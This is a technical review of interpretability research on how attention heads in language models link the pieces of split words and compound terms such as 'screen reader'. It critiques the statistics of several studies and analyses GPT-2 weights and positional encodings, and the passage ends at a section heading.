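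A head can link the tokens of a term even if it doesn't respond specifically to terms. For a two-token term, one previous-token head is enough to bring information about the first token to the second. Longer terms need more steps. If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" + "h" + "appiness", a previous-token head brings information about "un" to "h" and about "h" to "appiness". A second previous-token head in a later layer can then bring "appiness" some of what "h" received from "un". A model could therefore collect information about all the tokens of a term at its last position without any head that is selective for terms. It would do the same for "green reader", which isn't a term, so later components would have to detect which combinations are terms.

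### Subword-merging heads

Correia and colleagues found the first subword-merging head while studying a different question. They replaced softmax with α-entmax, a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Each head learned its own α between 1 (ordinary softmax) and 2 (much sparser weights). Removing most of the small weights made it easier to see what each head did.

One head in the first encoder layer, with an α of 1.91, mostly attended to the current token. When that token was part of a split or hyphenated word, the head often spread its weight over two or three neighbouring pieces of the same word. The head kept 99.09 percent of its weight within the current word. This figure is only weak evidence that the head links pieces, because it also counts a whole word's attention to itself. A head that always attended to its own position would score 100 percent.

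Their other score is more informative. For each word split into several pieces, it takes the largest share of attention weight that any piece gives to the others. Two heads scored 88.5 and 89.8 percent in the model with learned α, while no head in the ordinary softmax model exceeded 80 percent. But the score also includes single-token words, counting the weight they give to themselves, so these figures also mix merging with self-attention. The encoder has no causal mask, so "interpret" and "ability" can each attend to the other.

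Ferrando and Voita looked for such heads in Llama 2-7B, which does have a causal mask. Their definition has two conditions:

- In at least 70 percent of cases, a later piece of a word gets more than half of the head's contribution from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70 percent of cases, the head's total influence at the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005 percent.

The second condition excludes previous-token heads, which are just as active at the start of a word. Several heads in the lower layers met both conditions and were among the most important in their layers. If a head is nearly inactive at the first piece of a word, its attention from that piece probably goes to an attention sink.

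Under this definition, " reader" presumably counts as a first piece because it is a whole word, and a head that passes the test must contribute almost nothing at most first pieces. The subword-merging heads of Llama 2-7B are therefore unlikely to link "screen" to "reader", unless open compounds like this one are among the exceptions that the 70 percent threshold allows. Correia and colleagues' hyphenated words are closer to open compounds, but they contain a visible mark between their parts, which open compounds lack.

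Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, examined layer 2 head 5 of Pythia 2.8B on two sets of 16-token inputs. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word. The last token of these inputs attended most to the first token of the word and less to each token after that. This pattern was absent in the other set.

A previous-token head would have attended mainly to the third piece. A fixed preference for the token three places back would have appeared in both sets. The head therefore seems to respond to the word itself, or at least to its pieces belonging together.

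Lad and colleagues go further and write that heads of this kind contribute solely to building multi-token words. Two sets of inputs can't establish that, since the head might do something different on text outside both sets.

### Attention across 5,571 split words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured the average attention in each layer of Llama-2-7B instead of looking for a particular head. They took all 5,571 two-token words from 1,000 English Wikipedia documents, ran each through the model with its context, and averaged the attention weight from the second token to the first. As a control, they averaged the weight from one-token words to the token before them.

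Attention to the earlier piece was high in the first few layers and then fell by up to about 90 percent. The control followed a similar course, but with a much lower peak and higher values afterwards. Significance tests give this order, counting layers from 0:

| Layers | Which gives more weight to the token before it |
|---|---|
| 0 | One-token words |
| 1–2 | Second pieces of split words |
| 3–17 | One-token words |
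| 18, 21, 25, 27, 29, 30 | Second pieces of split words |
| 19, 20, 22–24, 26, 28 | One-token words |
| 31 | No significant difference |

Words of three and four tokens showed a similar trend. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers information from the earlier pieces and later attends little to them. They argue that the MLPs then retrieve the whole word, and they tested this with ablations.

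This is much better evidence than a single plot because the result covers thousands of words in ordinary text, and nobody chose a striking head or sentence. The control also addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, that some heads always attend to the previous token. Such a head would raise both averages equally, because the attended token is one position back in both groups. The difference in layers 1 and 2 must therefore come from something that distinguishes second pieces from whole words.

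The difference could have several causes, though. A second piece has no space before it, which marks it as continuing a word. Second pieces are also probably rarer than whole words, and the token before a whole word is often "the" or "of", which may attract less attention than a piece such as "interpret". The comparison can't separate these causes from recognition of the particular word. The missing space would be enough for a general rule, "attend to the previous token if this one continues a word", which would work even for words that weren't in the training data, but not for " reader", because that token begins with a space.

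These figures are also averages over the layer's 32 heads, so they don't show whether a rise comes from a single subword-merging head or from a general tendency across all of them.

The later layers are harder to interpret. By layer 3 the second token may already contain the relevant information from the first, which would explain why attention falls below the control. But attention may also fall because the heads shift it to a sink. Even a small attention weight can contribute substantially to a head's output if the value vector is long. The reversals after layer 17 have no clear pattern. With thousands of words in each group, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the table gives the direction of each difference but not its size.

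### A head with three behaviours

A head that links split words may do other things as well. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to re-examine an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. In a broad sample of text, they found three behaviours:

- It links the pieces of split words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".
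- It links the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" + "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, which was the behaviour already known.

If the head represents all three kinds of token pair in the same way, they could be a single behaviour. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat the analysis as a source of hypotheses, not a test, because directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention score. Still, the three behaviours covered most of the examples they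 looked at.

When Luger and colleagues tried the years from 1000 to 1999 one after another, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Earlier evidence had suggested that it handles all of them. Attention plots showed links between "1" and a three-digit token, and query-key feature attribution on individual examples paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed.

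The tokenizer splits 1987 the same way as 1986, so the form of the split can't explain the cut-off. The head must depend on which three digits follow the "1". Its response to split words could have similar gaps, which a handful of plots would not reveal. Likewise, if a head seems to link open compounds, strong attention in "screen reader" and "alt text" would not show that it also links "hot dog". The only way to find out is to run a long list of terms through the same sentence.

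The case also shows why a head can have several unrelated functions. An attention head can write in many directions, which lets it keep its outputs distinguishable. An MLP neuron writes along only one, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head that links split words can therefore also do something else, which is a good reason to doubt the word "solely" in Lad and colleagues' account.

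### Where a head attends and what it moves

Measuring attention over many texts can establish where a head attends and how regularly, but, like a single plot, it doesn't show what information the head moves. A later MLP can recognize "interpretability" if a head at "ability" copies the identity of "interpret", but not if the head adds only the information that the current word began one token earlier.

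When the Claude head attends from one newline to another, it helps compute the width of the current line, using the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer. A heavy line between two newlines in an attention plot doesn't show this. The head's outputs for split words form a separate cluster, so it probably moves different information for them, but the clustering doesn't identify what that information is.

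Ferrando and Voita's measure also shows how much of the vector at a later piece comes from each head. They call a head important when it contributes a large share of that vector. A head can be important in this sense even if later layers don't use the information and the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

To find that out, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used activation patching in Llama2-7B to find where information from a word's first token reaches the second. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs, more than any other single component. Layer 1 is also one of the two early layers where Kaplan and colleagues found extra attention to the first piece, so in this case the attention pattern pointed to the right layer.

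### Whether a label carries over to other texts

A label such as "previous-token head" summarizes what a head did on some sample of text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether such labels hold when the sample changes. It classifies heads by their average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction to targets such as the previous token and the start token. Across different samples of inputs, 77 to 87 percent of heads kept the same label. The paper assigned its own labels rather than reusing earlier ones because a head's role depends on the kind of input.

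A head's importance can vary greatly with the subject of the text. Ferrando and Voita compared the importance of heads in Llama 2-7B on general text, program code, several languages and arithmetic. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on general text. A head that seems inactive on ordinary sentences might therefore be active in technical writing, where terms such as "screen reader" are more common.

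Ferrando and Voita found that the first full stop in a text often acts like a second start token, and later tokens attend to it as a sink. This happened in a sentence that begins "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas", where the full stop marks an abbreviation. In a plot of that sentence, a reader could easily mistake a heavy line from "Thomas" to the full stop for a link within the name.

### Whether it carries over to other seeds and models

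Training usually starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Two models with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with different heads. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 to do the same thing in a retrained model. "Layer 2 head 5" therefore identifies a head in one trained copy of Pythia 2.8B. Because the layer is not arbitrary, a finding about that head might still hold in other copies, but at most in a general form such as "an early layer contains a head that attends to the first piece of a word".

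*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured each head's average attention to the previous token at various points in training, in four sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. Within each size, previous-token heads appeared at very similar times across seeds. The timing varied more between sizes but was still similar. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher average attention to the previous token. Trott calls the measurement purely behavioural because it doesn't test what the heads are for.

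Previous-token heads are about the easiest case, because they are simple and useful for almost any text. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads of small GPT-style models without first deciding what each head does. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer model. For every head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy by the cosine similarity of the attention patterns, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions.

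In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. This pattern across layers looks encouraging for subword-merging heads, which researchers have mostly found in early layers.

But a high score doesn't prove that a particular kind of head recurs. Heads in the early layers also resembled one another within a single model, which makes a close match easier to find. Attention sinks can inflate the score too. Suppose two heads each put 0.95 of their weight on the first token, and one puts the remaining 0.05 on the previous token while the other puts it on the current one. Their similarity for that row is 0.997, although they differ in the part that matters for linking a term's tokens.

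Subword-merging heads appear in early layers of a translation encoder, Llama 2-7B, Pythia 2.8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that the function is common. However, these findings come from separate studies, each with its own criterion. Correia and colleagues' head mostly attends to the current token, even when that token is a whole word, so it might well fail Ferrando and Voita's requirement that a head be almost inactive at first pieces. The Claude head might pass, because newlines are rare enough to fit within the 30 percent of exceptions, and its other behaviours would then go unnoticed. None of these studies applied one definition to several seeds of the same model.

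There is even less evidence on heads that respond to meaning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that might help a model choose between the senses of an ambiguous word, and found that they emerged in similar ways in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. Choosing a sense is closer to what "screen reader" requires, since "reader" has to take its sense from "screen", but choosing between a word's existing senses is different from forming the meaning of a compound.

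## The "screen reader" studies across training and model size

Two studies from 2026 measured attention within terms from web accessibility, the practice of making websites usable for disabled people. Trisha Salas compared models of different sizes, and Khanh-Dung Tran then followed three models through training. Salas concludes that a model needs a certain kind of binding to define such terms, and Tran concludes that binding comes before competence. Salas's figures come from the paper's abstract, and Tran's come from the summary that accompanies the code. Neither text gives a formula for binding or describes control phrases.

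### Tran's design and the EB* score

*Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (Tran, 2026) tests Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The 12 prompts cover three terms, including "screen reader" and "alt text" (a written description of an image), with two tasks per term and two variants of each task. The scoring covers both recognizing and generating an answer.

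The binding score is called EB*, for "effective binding". Without the formula, its scale is the best clue to what it measures. Tran reports an effect for values above 0.6. A plain average of attention weights over all heads could hardly get that high, since the previous token's share is only about 3 percent in Oskin's count. EB* therefore probably either rescales the weights or picks out the strongest heads, many of which will be previous-token heads.

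The obvious control would be to compute the same score for ordinary phrases such as "green reader". Tran's 12 prompts don't allow this comparison because they are all about the three accessibility terms.

*Start Making Sense(s)* shows why such controls matter. Rivière and Trott used sentences in which the word before an ambiguous noun settles its meaning, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave this word an average weight of 0.76, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. A significant difference remained after they subtracted the head's average attention to the previous token in general. But when they inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head mostly attended to "of". Another head in the same layer kept attending to "friendly". In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed the subtraction test, and some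 heads still attended to the right word after the insertion.

So a head can pass the subtraction test and still depend on position. Researchers can't use the insertion test on open compounds like "screen reader", because "screen sort of reader" is no longer the term. This makes the comparison with ordinary phrases more important.

### Whether binding comes before competence

Tran reports that binding precedes competence in the 160M and 2.8B models, with Spearman correlations of 0.33 to 0.34 and p-values below 0.001. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.33 is modest, and the p-value probably makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. A correlation of that size needs roughly 100 observations to reach p = 0.001. There are 96 combinations of the twelve prompts and eight checkpoints, so the test seems to treat each combination as independent.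 But the four prompts for each term are closely related, and all eight checkpoints come from one training run. With 24 observations, one for each term at each checkpoint, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.12.

A correlation also doesn't show which quantity came first. Binding and competence both tend to rise during training, and any two rising quantities will correlate. Showing that binding leads would require removing the general upward trend, then finding that binding at one checkpoint predicts competence at the next better than competence predicts later binding. Tran calls the result "lead-lag", but it isn't clear from the summary whether the correlation was computed with a lag.

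Even a real lead could have an ordinary explanation. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked several kinds of attention head through the training of Pythia 1B, one of Tran's three models. Each test sequence had 256 mostly random tokens. Xu looked for the first checkpoint at which at least 30 of the model's 128 heads gave the previous token a weight of about 0.12 or more, which is 30 times an even share of attention. The model reached this point after step 512 and by step 3,000, about 2 percent of the way through training.

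Since the tokens were random, those heads can't have been responding to terms. Yet any score that counts their attention to " screen" would rise in the first few thousand steps, long before the model could explain what a screen reader is. Binding would then precede competence at accessibility terms, as it would for nearly anything difficult. Tran, in a forum post signed Dung, proposes using the score to detect latent knowledge before a model performs reliably. For that to work, the score would need to rise earlier or further for terms the model is about to learn than for phrases with no particular meaning.

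In the 1B model, EB* levels off by step 15,000, about a tenth of the way through training, while the model's answers keep improving until the end at step 143,000. Tran calls this decoupling. It is compatible with binding coming first, but it means the score can't explain most of the improvement.

Attention sinks may contribute to the plateau. Xu found that, in the same model, the share of heads that mainly single out the first token grew from 11 percent at step 3,000 to 46 percent at step 38,000 and 58 percent at the end of training. Unless EB* corrects for the weight that sinks take from " screen", it could stop rising even while the heads carry more useful information.

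### The few-shot result

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Tran found that this raised the score at 160M and step 15,000 by 61.1 percentage points, a relative gain of 183 percent, which implies a rise from about 33 to 94 percent. If each answer is scored right or wrong, 12 prompts can't produce a 61.1-point change, because seven more correct answers would add 58.3 points and eight would add 66.7. A rise from 6 to 17 correct answers out of 18 matches both figures.

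Tran interprets the gain as knowledge the model already had but could not yet show, and says it appears when EB* exceeds 0.6. But the experiment covered only three conditions, which are too few to locate a threshold, and the 61 points come from one of them. Solved examples also show the model the expected answer format, which could help at any level of binding. A more convincing experiment would give the same examples to many checkpoints with high and low EB*, and include terms the model has had little chance to learn.

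### The ablations

Tran then ablated the binding heads. The score changed by −16.7 percent at 160M and +33.3 percent at 2.8B. From this, Tran concludes that the heads are necessary in the small model and interfere in the large one. The summary does not say whether the percentages are points or relative changes, or how many prompts they cover. All of the following would fit:

| If the figures are | −16.7% at 160M | +33.3% at 2.8B |
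|---|---|---|
| Points on all 12 prompts | 2 fewer correct | 4 more correct |
| Points on the 6 prompts of one task | 1 fewer correct | 2 more correct |
| Relative changes | for example, from 6 correct to 5 | for example, from 3 correct to 4 |

The reversal could easily be noise. Even in the first row, which is the most favourable to Tran, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125 if four prompts went from wrong to right and none went the other way. For the two prompts at 160M, it would give p = 0.5.

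Ablating any head disturbs a model somewhat, so the result also needs a comparison with other heads. Xu ablated heads in Pythia 1B and a second model and compared each effect with the effect of ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Xu used four to eight random selections because the models solved only 4 to 5 percent of the test items at the end of training, and a single selection could shift the result by several points. Tran mentions no such comparison in the summary.

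Other work on Pythia suggests that ablations have less effect as models grow. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, who performs the action. Performance changed by −8.3 percent at 70M, −1.5 percent at 160M and +0.5 percent at 410M, while random controls stayed within half a point of zero. The +0.5 has an uncertainty of 1.5 points over five seeds, so it is not evidence that the neurons interfere. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, ablating the selected heads did about 30 times more damage in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M. One likely reason is redundancy, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads and some may do overlapping work. If the effect keeps shrinking with size, noise from 12 prompts would sometimes make the measured change positive at 2.8B. To show that the heads interfere, the improvement would have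 to hold up on many more prompts and exceed the change from ablating random heads.

The checkpoint at which Tran selected the heads also matters, because the heads responsible for a function can change during training. Xu found this for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In Pythia 1B, Xu compared the set of heads that first performed this function with the final set, and only a third of the heads in either set were in both. Removing three of the early heads lowered performance by 10.2 points when they first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks. In the same model, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that two heads in layer 15 at first carried almost all the information for subject-verb agreement, but that a head in layer 13 was the most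 important from step 18,000 onwards. Such shifts often came after the model's behaviour had stabilized.

The heads could therefore change while the EB* curve stays flat, and heads selected at one checkpoint might be the wrong ones to ablate at another. Previous-token heads are more stable. Xu found only marginal turnover among them in Pythia 1B. If Tran's binding heads also stayed nearly the same from the first few thousand steps on, that would be a further sign that they are previous-token heads.

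### Salas's comparison of model sizes

Salas studied Pythia models from 160M to 12B and four sizes of GPT-2. Every model bound the terms in its early layers, but the binding persisted into late layers in only some of them. This late binding appeared in every model that correctly defined the core terms and in none that failed to. Salas calls late binding an apparent "necessary structural condition" for defining the terms correctly.

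The ability to define a term appeared at different model sizes for different terms. Models could define "screen reader", "alt text" and "skip link" (a link for jumping past a page's menus) from about 2.8B parameters, and WCAG (Web Content Accessibility Guidelines) from 6.9B. No model got ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) right, and models of every size produced confident, plausible but wrong expansions of the acronym.

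Previous-token heads would produce the early binding seen in every model. If Salas used raw attention weights, the difference between layers might also have a general cause. In Xu's final Pythia 1B, no head in layers 0 to 3 was a sink. Five to eight of the eight heads in each layer were sinks in layers 4 to 12, and four or five were in each of the last three layers. Attention between almost any two adjacent words could therefore start strong, weaken in the middle layers and partly recover near the end. Salas reports a similar late recovery at 12B, where a group of binding heads becomes active again near the output, and finds that the effect grows steadily with model size. Xu studied only models of about 1B (one of them with 7B parameters in total), so the growth can't yet be attributed to sinks. Measuring "green reader" in the same way would show how much of the pattern is specific to the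 compound terms.

### Late binding as a "necessary condition"

Salas's claim rests on at most eleven models, seven from Pythia and four from GPT-2. The successful ones seem to be Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, the three largest of the eleven. The evidence is therefore that late binding and correct definitions appear at about the same model size. Any other property that separates the three largest models from the rest would correlate with correct definitions just as well. For example, their residual streams have at least 2,560 numbers per position, but this doesn't show that a model needs that width to define "screen reader".

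Model size is a plausible common cause of late binding and correct definitions, because it improves many other things too. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Pythia's internal distances between uses of an ambiguous word explained 15 percent of the variation in human judgments at 14M parameters, 52 percent at 410M and 60 percent at 6.9B. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found that, in several subject areas, recognizable features appear at particular model sizes and points in training. Late binding and correct definitions could each have such a threshold without one depending on the other.

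The claim also depends on how one tests for the ability. Salas found that models prefer correct definitions before they can produce them, so a model without late binding may already choose the right definition. Late binding would then be necessary for stating the definition but not for recognizing it. Tran's few-shot result also suggests this. The 160M model, which has no late binding on Salas's account, reportedly answered 94 percent of the questions correctly after a few examples. Either it had some usable information about the terms, or the examples gave too much help.

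Models that could define accessibility concepts still couldn't reliably find violations of them in code, across 15 prompts that asked in three different ways. Their failures ranged from spreading probability over many continuations to repeating something with great confidence, depending on how they were asked. So even in models that combine late binding with correct definitions, a correct definition doesn't reliably show that the model can apply the concept.

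Several tests could hold model size constant. Pythia 2.8B can define "screen reader" but not WCAG, so it should show late binding only for "screen reader", although the tokenizer may split an abbreviation too differently from an open compound for a clean comparison. Pythia also has 154 public checkpoints for each size, which could show when late binding appears during training. In the 2.8B model, it should appear no later than the first correct definitions, and later or not at all for terms that the model never learns.

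The most direct test is to remove late binding from a model that can define the terms. If late binding is necessary, the model should no longer be able to define them, while removing the same number of other late heads should do much less damage. Tran's 2.8B ablation is the closest to this test, and it raised the score. That result doesn't support Salas's claim, but it is too uncertain to refute it, and the heads Tran removed may not have been the late ones.

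## What the weights show before any text is run

The attention scores in GPT-2's first layer depend only on the tokens in the text and their positions. The weights therefore determine how each head would score any pair of tokens at any distance, and you can calculate those scores without choosing a prompt. You can also separate a head's general preference for nearby tokens from its preference for " screen", which Tran's and Salas's published figures don't allow.

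### The query-key and value-output matrices

The attention formula uses four matrices per head, but they act in pairs. Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair into one matrix:

```
query-key matrix:      W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ     s(i, j) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d

value-output matrix:   W_VO = W_V W_O      output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of α(i, j) xⱼ W_VO
```

The query-key matrix determines where the head attends, and the value-output matrix determines what it writes. Applying either one to every pair of vocabulary entries gives a table of about 2.5 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000.

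The value-output matrix acts only on the attended token. Apart from position, a first-layer head therefore moves the same vector from " screen" to " reader" as to " door", multiplied by a different attention weight. Elhage and colleagues show that in small one-layer models without MLPs, if a single head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending to "keep", it must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Likewise, one first-layer head can't write anything specific to "screen reader", so later components have to detect the combination.

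A head's output may also have little to do with joining tokens. In one of these small models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. A copying head that attended from " reader" to " screen" would mainly make another " screen" more likely.

### Six terms of a first-layer score

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took apart the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The input at each position is a vector e for the token plus a learned vector p for the position. Layer normalization then rescales this sum, mainly by dividing it by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query, and this produces the b in the last two terms:

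```
√d · s(i, j) =   eᵢ W_QK eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)     token with token
               + pᵢ W_QK pⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)     position with position
               + pᵢ W_QK eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)     attending position with attended token
               + eᵢ W_QK pⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)     attending token with attended position
               + b eⱼᵀ / σⱼ                attended token alone
               + b pⱼᵀ / σⱼ                attended position alone
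```

W_QK and b here also include the fixed parts of layer normalization. The keys have a bias too, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it doesn't change the softmax output.

Kamoda and colleagues removed each term and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the two terms that mix a token with a position had little effect. The token-with-token term measures the affinity between two particular tokens, and the two purely positional terms create a preference for nearby positions.

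The attended-token term also matters. In head 7 (counting from 0), it has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head favours rare tokens whatever the attending token is. This gives some support to the suspicion that rarity explains part of the extra attention that Kaplan and colleagues found between the pieces of split words.

### Which earlier tokens a token favours

To find the affinities of "iens", Kamoda and colleagues held it fixed as the attending token and computed the first term against all 50,257 vocabulary entries. In both head 4 and head 7, " sap" scores highest, which gives "sapiens". In head 7, "Al" is second, as in "Aliens". For "tarian", "Liber" scores highest in head 4, as in "Libertarian".

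The affinities extend to names of several words. For " Jackson", head 7 ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest. The paper's appendix has the same names in a different order, with " Michael" first, so the exact ranks are uncertain. It also lists other terms made of separate words:

| Attending token | Earlier tokens that head 7 favours, with rank |
|---|---|
| " Korea" | " North" (1), " South" (3) |
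| " Einstein" | " Albert" (1) |
| " chloride" | " aluminum" (1), " copper" (3), " vinyl" (6), " sodium" (7) |
| " century" | " 21" (1), " twentieth" (6) |

These examples are more relevant to "screen reader" than "sapiens" is. "Vinyl chloride" is an open compound, and " chloride" begins with a space, so its spelling doesn't mark it as the continuation of a term. The subword-merging heads of Llama 2-7B are nearly inactive at most tokens that begin a word, whereas head 7 favours a suitable partner in both cases.

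But Kamoda and colleagues chose these pairs because the pairs support detokenization. The list for " chloride" leaves out the tokens ranked 2, 4 and 5, which could be spelling variants or unrelated words.

### Scores for all twelve heads

To test this without relying on chosen examples, the researchers compared the affinities with counts of adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a token that comes before "iens" in the text has a higher affinity than a token picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5. For "iens", head 7 reaches 0.90 and head 1 only 0.57. They then averaged each head's AUROC over all attending tokens.

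For comparison, the forum post *positional kernels of attention heads* calculates how each head would spread its attention if every token were identical, which leaves only the effect of position.

| Head | Average AUROC | Attention by position alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local |
| 11 | 0.81 | nearly uniform |
| 6 | 0.79 | slow decay |
| 0 | 0.73 | slow decay |
| 4 | 0.69 | local |
| 3 | 0.63 | local |
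| 10 | 0.62 | slow decay |
| 2 | 0.55 | slow decay |
| 8 | 0.44 | slow decay |
| 1 | 0.40 | slow decay |
| 9 | 0.40 | slow decay |
| 5 | 0.29 | nearly uniform |

Head 7 is the best candidate for linking the tokens of a term, since it has the highest AUROC and is one of only three local heads, where "local" means about the last five tokens. Head 11 scores almost as high but barely distinguishes near tokens from distant ones, so it would attend to a "screen" far back in the text about as readily as to the one before " reader". According to *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, six other heads share a slow decay over about 50 tokens and together produce something close to a bag of tokens, a summary that mostly ignores word order.

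Head 5 scores 0.29, so it gives real predecessors lower affinities than random tokens. Earlier work found that heads 1, 5 and 10 attend to previous copies of the current token. Since a word rarely follows itself, this behavior may explain some of the low scores, though head 10 still reaches 0.62.

Even low-scoring heads produce convincing examples. For " Obama", head 1 ranks " Barack" third and head 5 ranks it fifth. A list of sensible pairs is poor evidence that a head specializes in linking terms, and the average over the vocabulary is much better. But the average relies on counts of every adjacent pair, whether or not the pair forms a term. Favouring either "the" or " screen" as the token before " reader" raises a head's score, and the more common pair raises it more.

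### How affinity and nearness combine

The attended-position term rises steadily along the text. Since the causal mask blocks everything after the attending token, this term scores the nearest tokens highest. The position-with-position term oscillates, but it is also high for nearby tokens. After softmax, the two terms together put most of the weight on the closest positions, and the oscillation almost disappears.

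Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction against the attention weights on real text at position 500. It matched head 7 well but not head 1. They attribute the mismatch to head 1's strong tendency to attend to copies of the current token.

Affinity and nearness add in the score, so their effects multiply in the weight. Suppose the text is "the screen flickered, so the new screen reader". Here are invented values for just three of the tokens that " reader" can attend to. The scores have not yet been divided by √d, which is 8 in GPT-2 small.

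| Attended token | Affinity | Positional terms | Share from affinity alone | Share from position alone | Share from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first " screen" | 16 | 8 | 47% | 8% | 11% |
| " new" | 0 | 20 | 6% | 35% | 7% |
| second " screen" | 16 | 24 | 47% | 57% | 82% |

Affinity alone doesn't distinguish the two screens, and position alone gives a lot of weight to " new", but together they single out the right token. This would work for any pair the model has often encountered, such as a compound or a common adjective and its noun.

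The calculation doesn't explain how the head avoids linking tokens that don't belong together. Joining a word to its neighbour is unnecessary when neither is part of a larger term, so Kamoda and colleagues expect that some switch turns off attention to nearby tokens in those cases. They leave finding it to future work.

### How a head finds the previous token

A head needs some information about position to attend to the previous token reliably. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head whose scores depend only on content can't learn to do this for every text. The proof uses repeated tokens, which such a head can't tell apart.

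GPT-2 uses learned absolute encoding, with a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. To find the previous token, a head has to learn how each position's vector relates to the one before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is simpler if the position vectors trace sine waves, because moving back one position then amounts to a rotation, which W_QK can perform. The waves in Kamoda and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 learns something of this kind, alongside the steadily rising term.

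Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, has the rotation built in. It divides the queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the content of the two vectors and the distance between them:

```
s(i, j) = qᵢ R(j − i) kⱼᵀ / √d
```

R(j − i) rotates each pair by its own fixed angle times the distance. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

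Barbero and colleagues show how to build a previous-token head from this. All the keys have the same content, and the query is that key turned by one step, so it lines up exactly with the key one position back. In the fastest pair, a key one step from the previous token gets 54 percent of the maximum score, and a key six steps from it gets 96 percent, because 6 radians is nearly a full turn. The other pairs turn at different speeds and don't line up again at the same distance, so the sum over many pairs is highest for the previous token.

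The researchers found a head much like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B, and it relied mainly on the fastest pairs. Most heads in the model rely more on the slow pairs, whose angles hardly change between neighbouring tokens, and the researchers suspect that these pairs carry information about meaning. One head seems to use both fast and slow pairs. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. This resembles the combination of affinity and nearness in GPT-2.

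Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) is simpler. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

```
s(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d − m (i − j)
```

The slope m is fixed in advance and differs between heads. With eight heads, it runs from 1/2 down to 1/256. If the content scores are equal, the head with the steepest slope gives a token ten positions back about 1 percent of the weight it gives the previous token, while the head with the shallowest slope gives it about 97 percent. Since the current token has no penalty, a head that attends mainly to the previous token must learn to give the current one a lower content score.

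Kamoda and colleagues suggest that attention to near tokens may be obvious in models with ALiBi or RoPE, because the designers set the position rules before training. That is true of ALiBi but doubtful for RoPE. Su, Lu and colleagues argued that RoPE makes attention decay with distance, but Barbero and colleagues show that this depends on special assumptions about the queries and keys. With random queries and keys, the expected score is the same at every distance, and for any distance, some query and key will make the weight largest there. A RoPE model therefore has to learn to favour the previous token. The position encoding may also affect how many layers detokenization takes.

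### One layer, and co-occurrence

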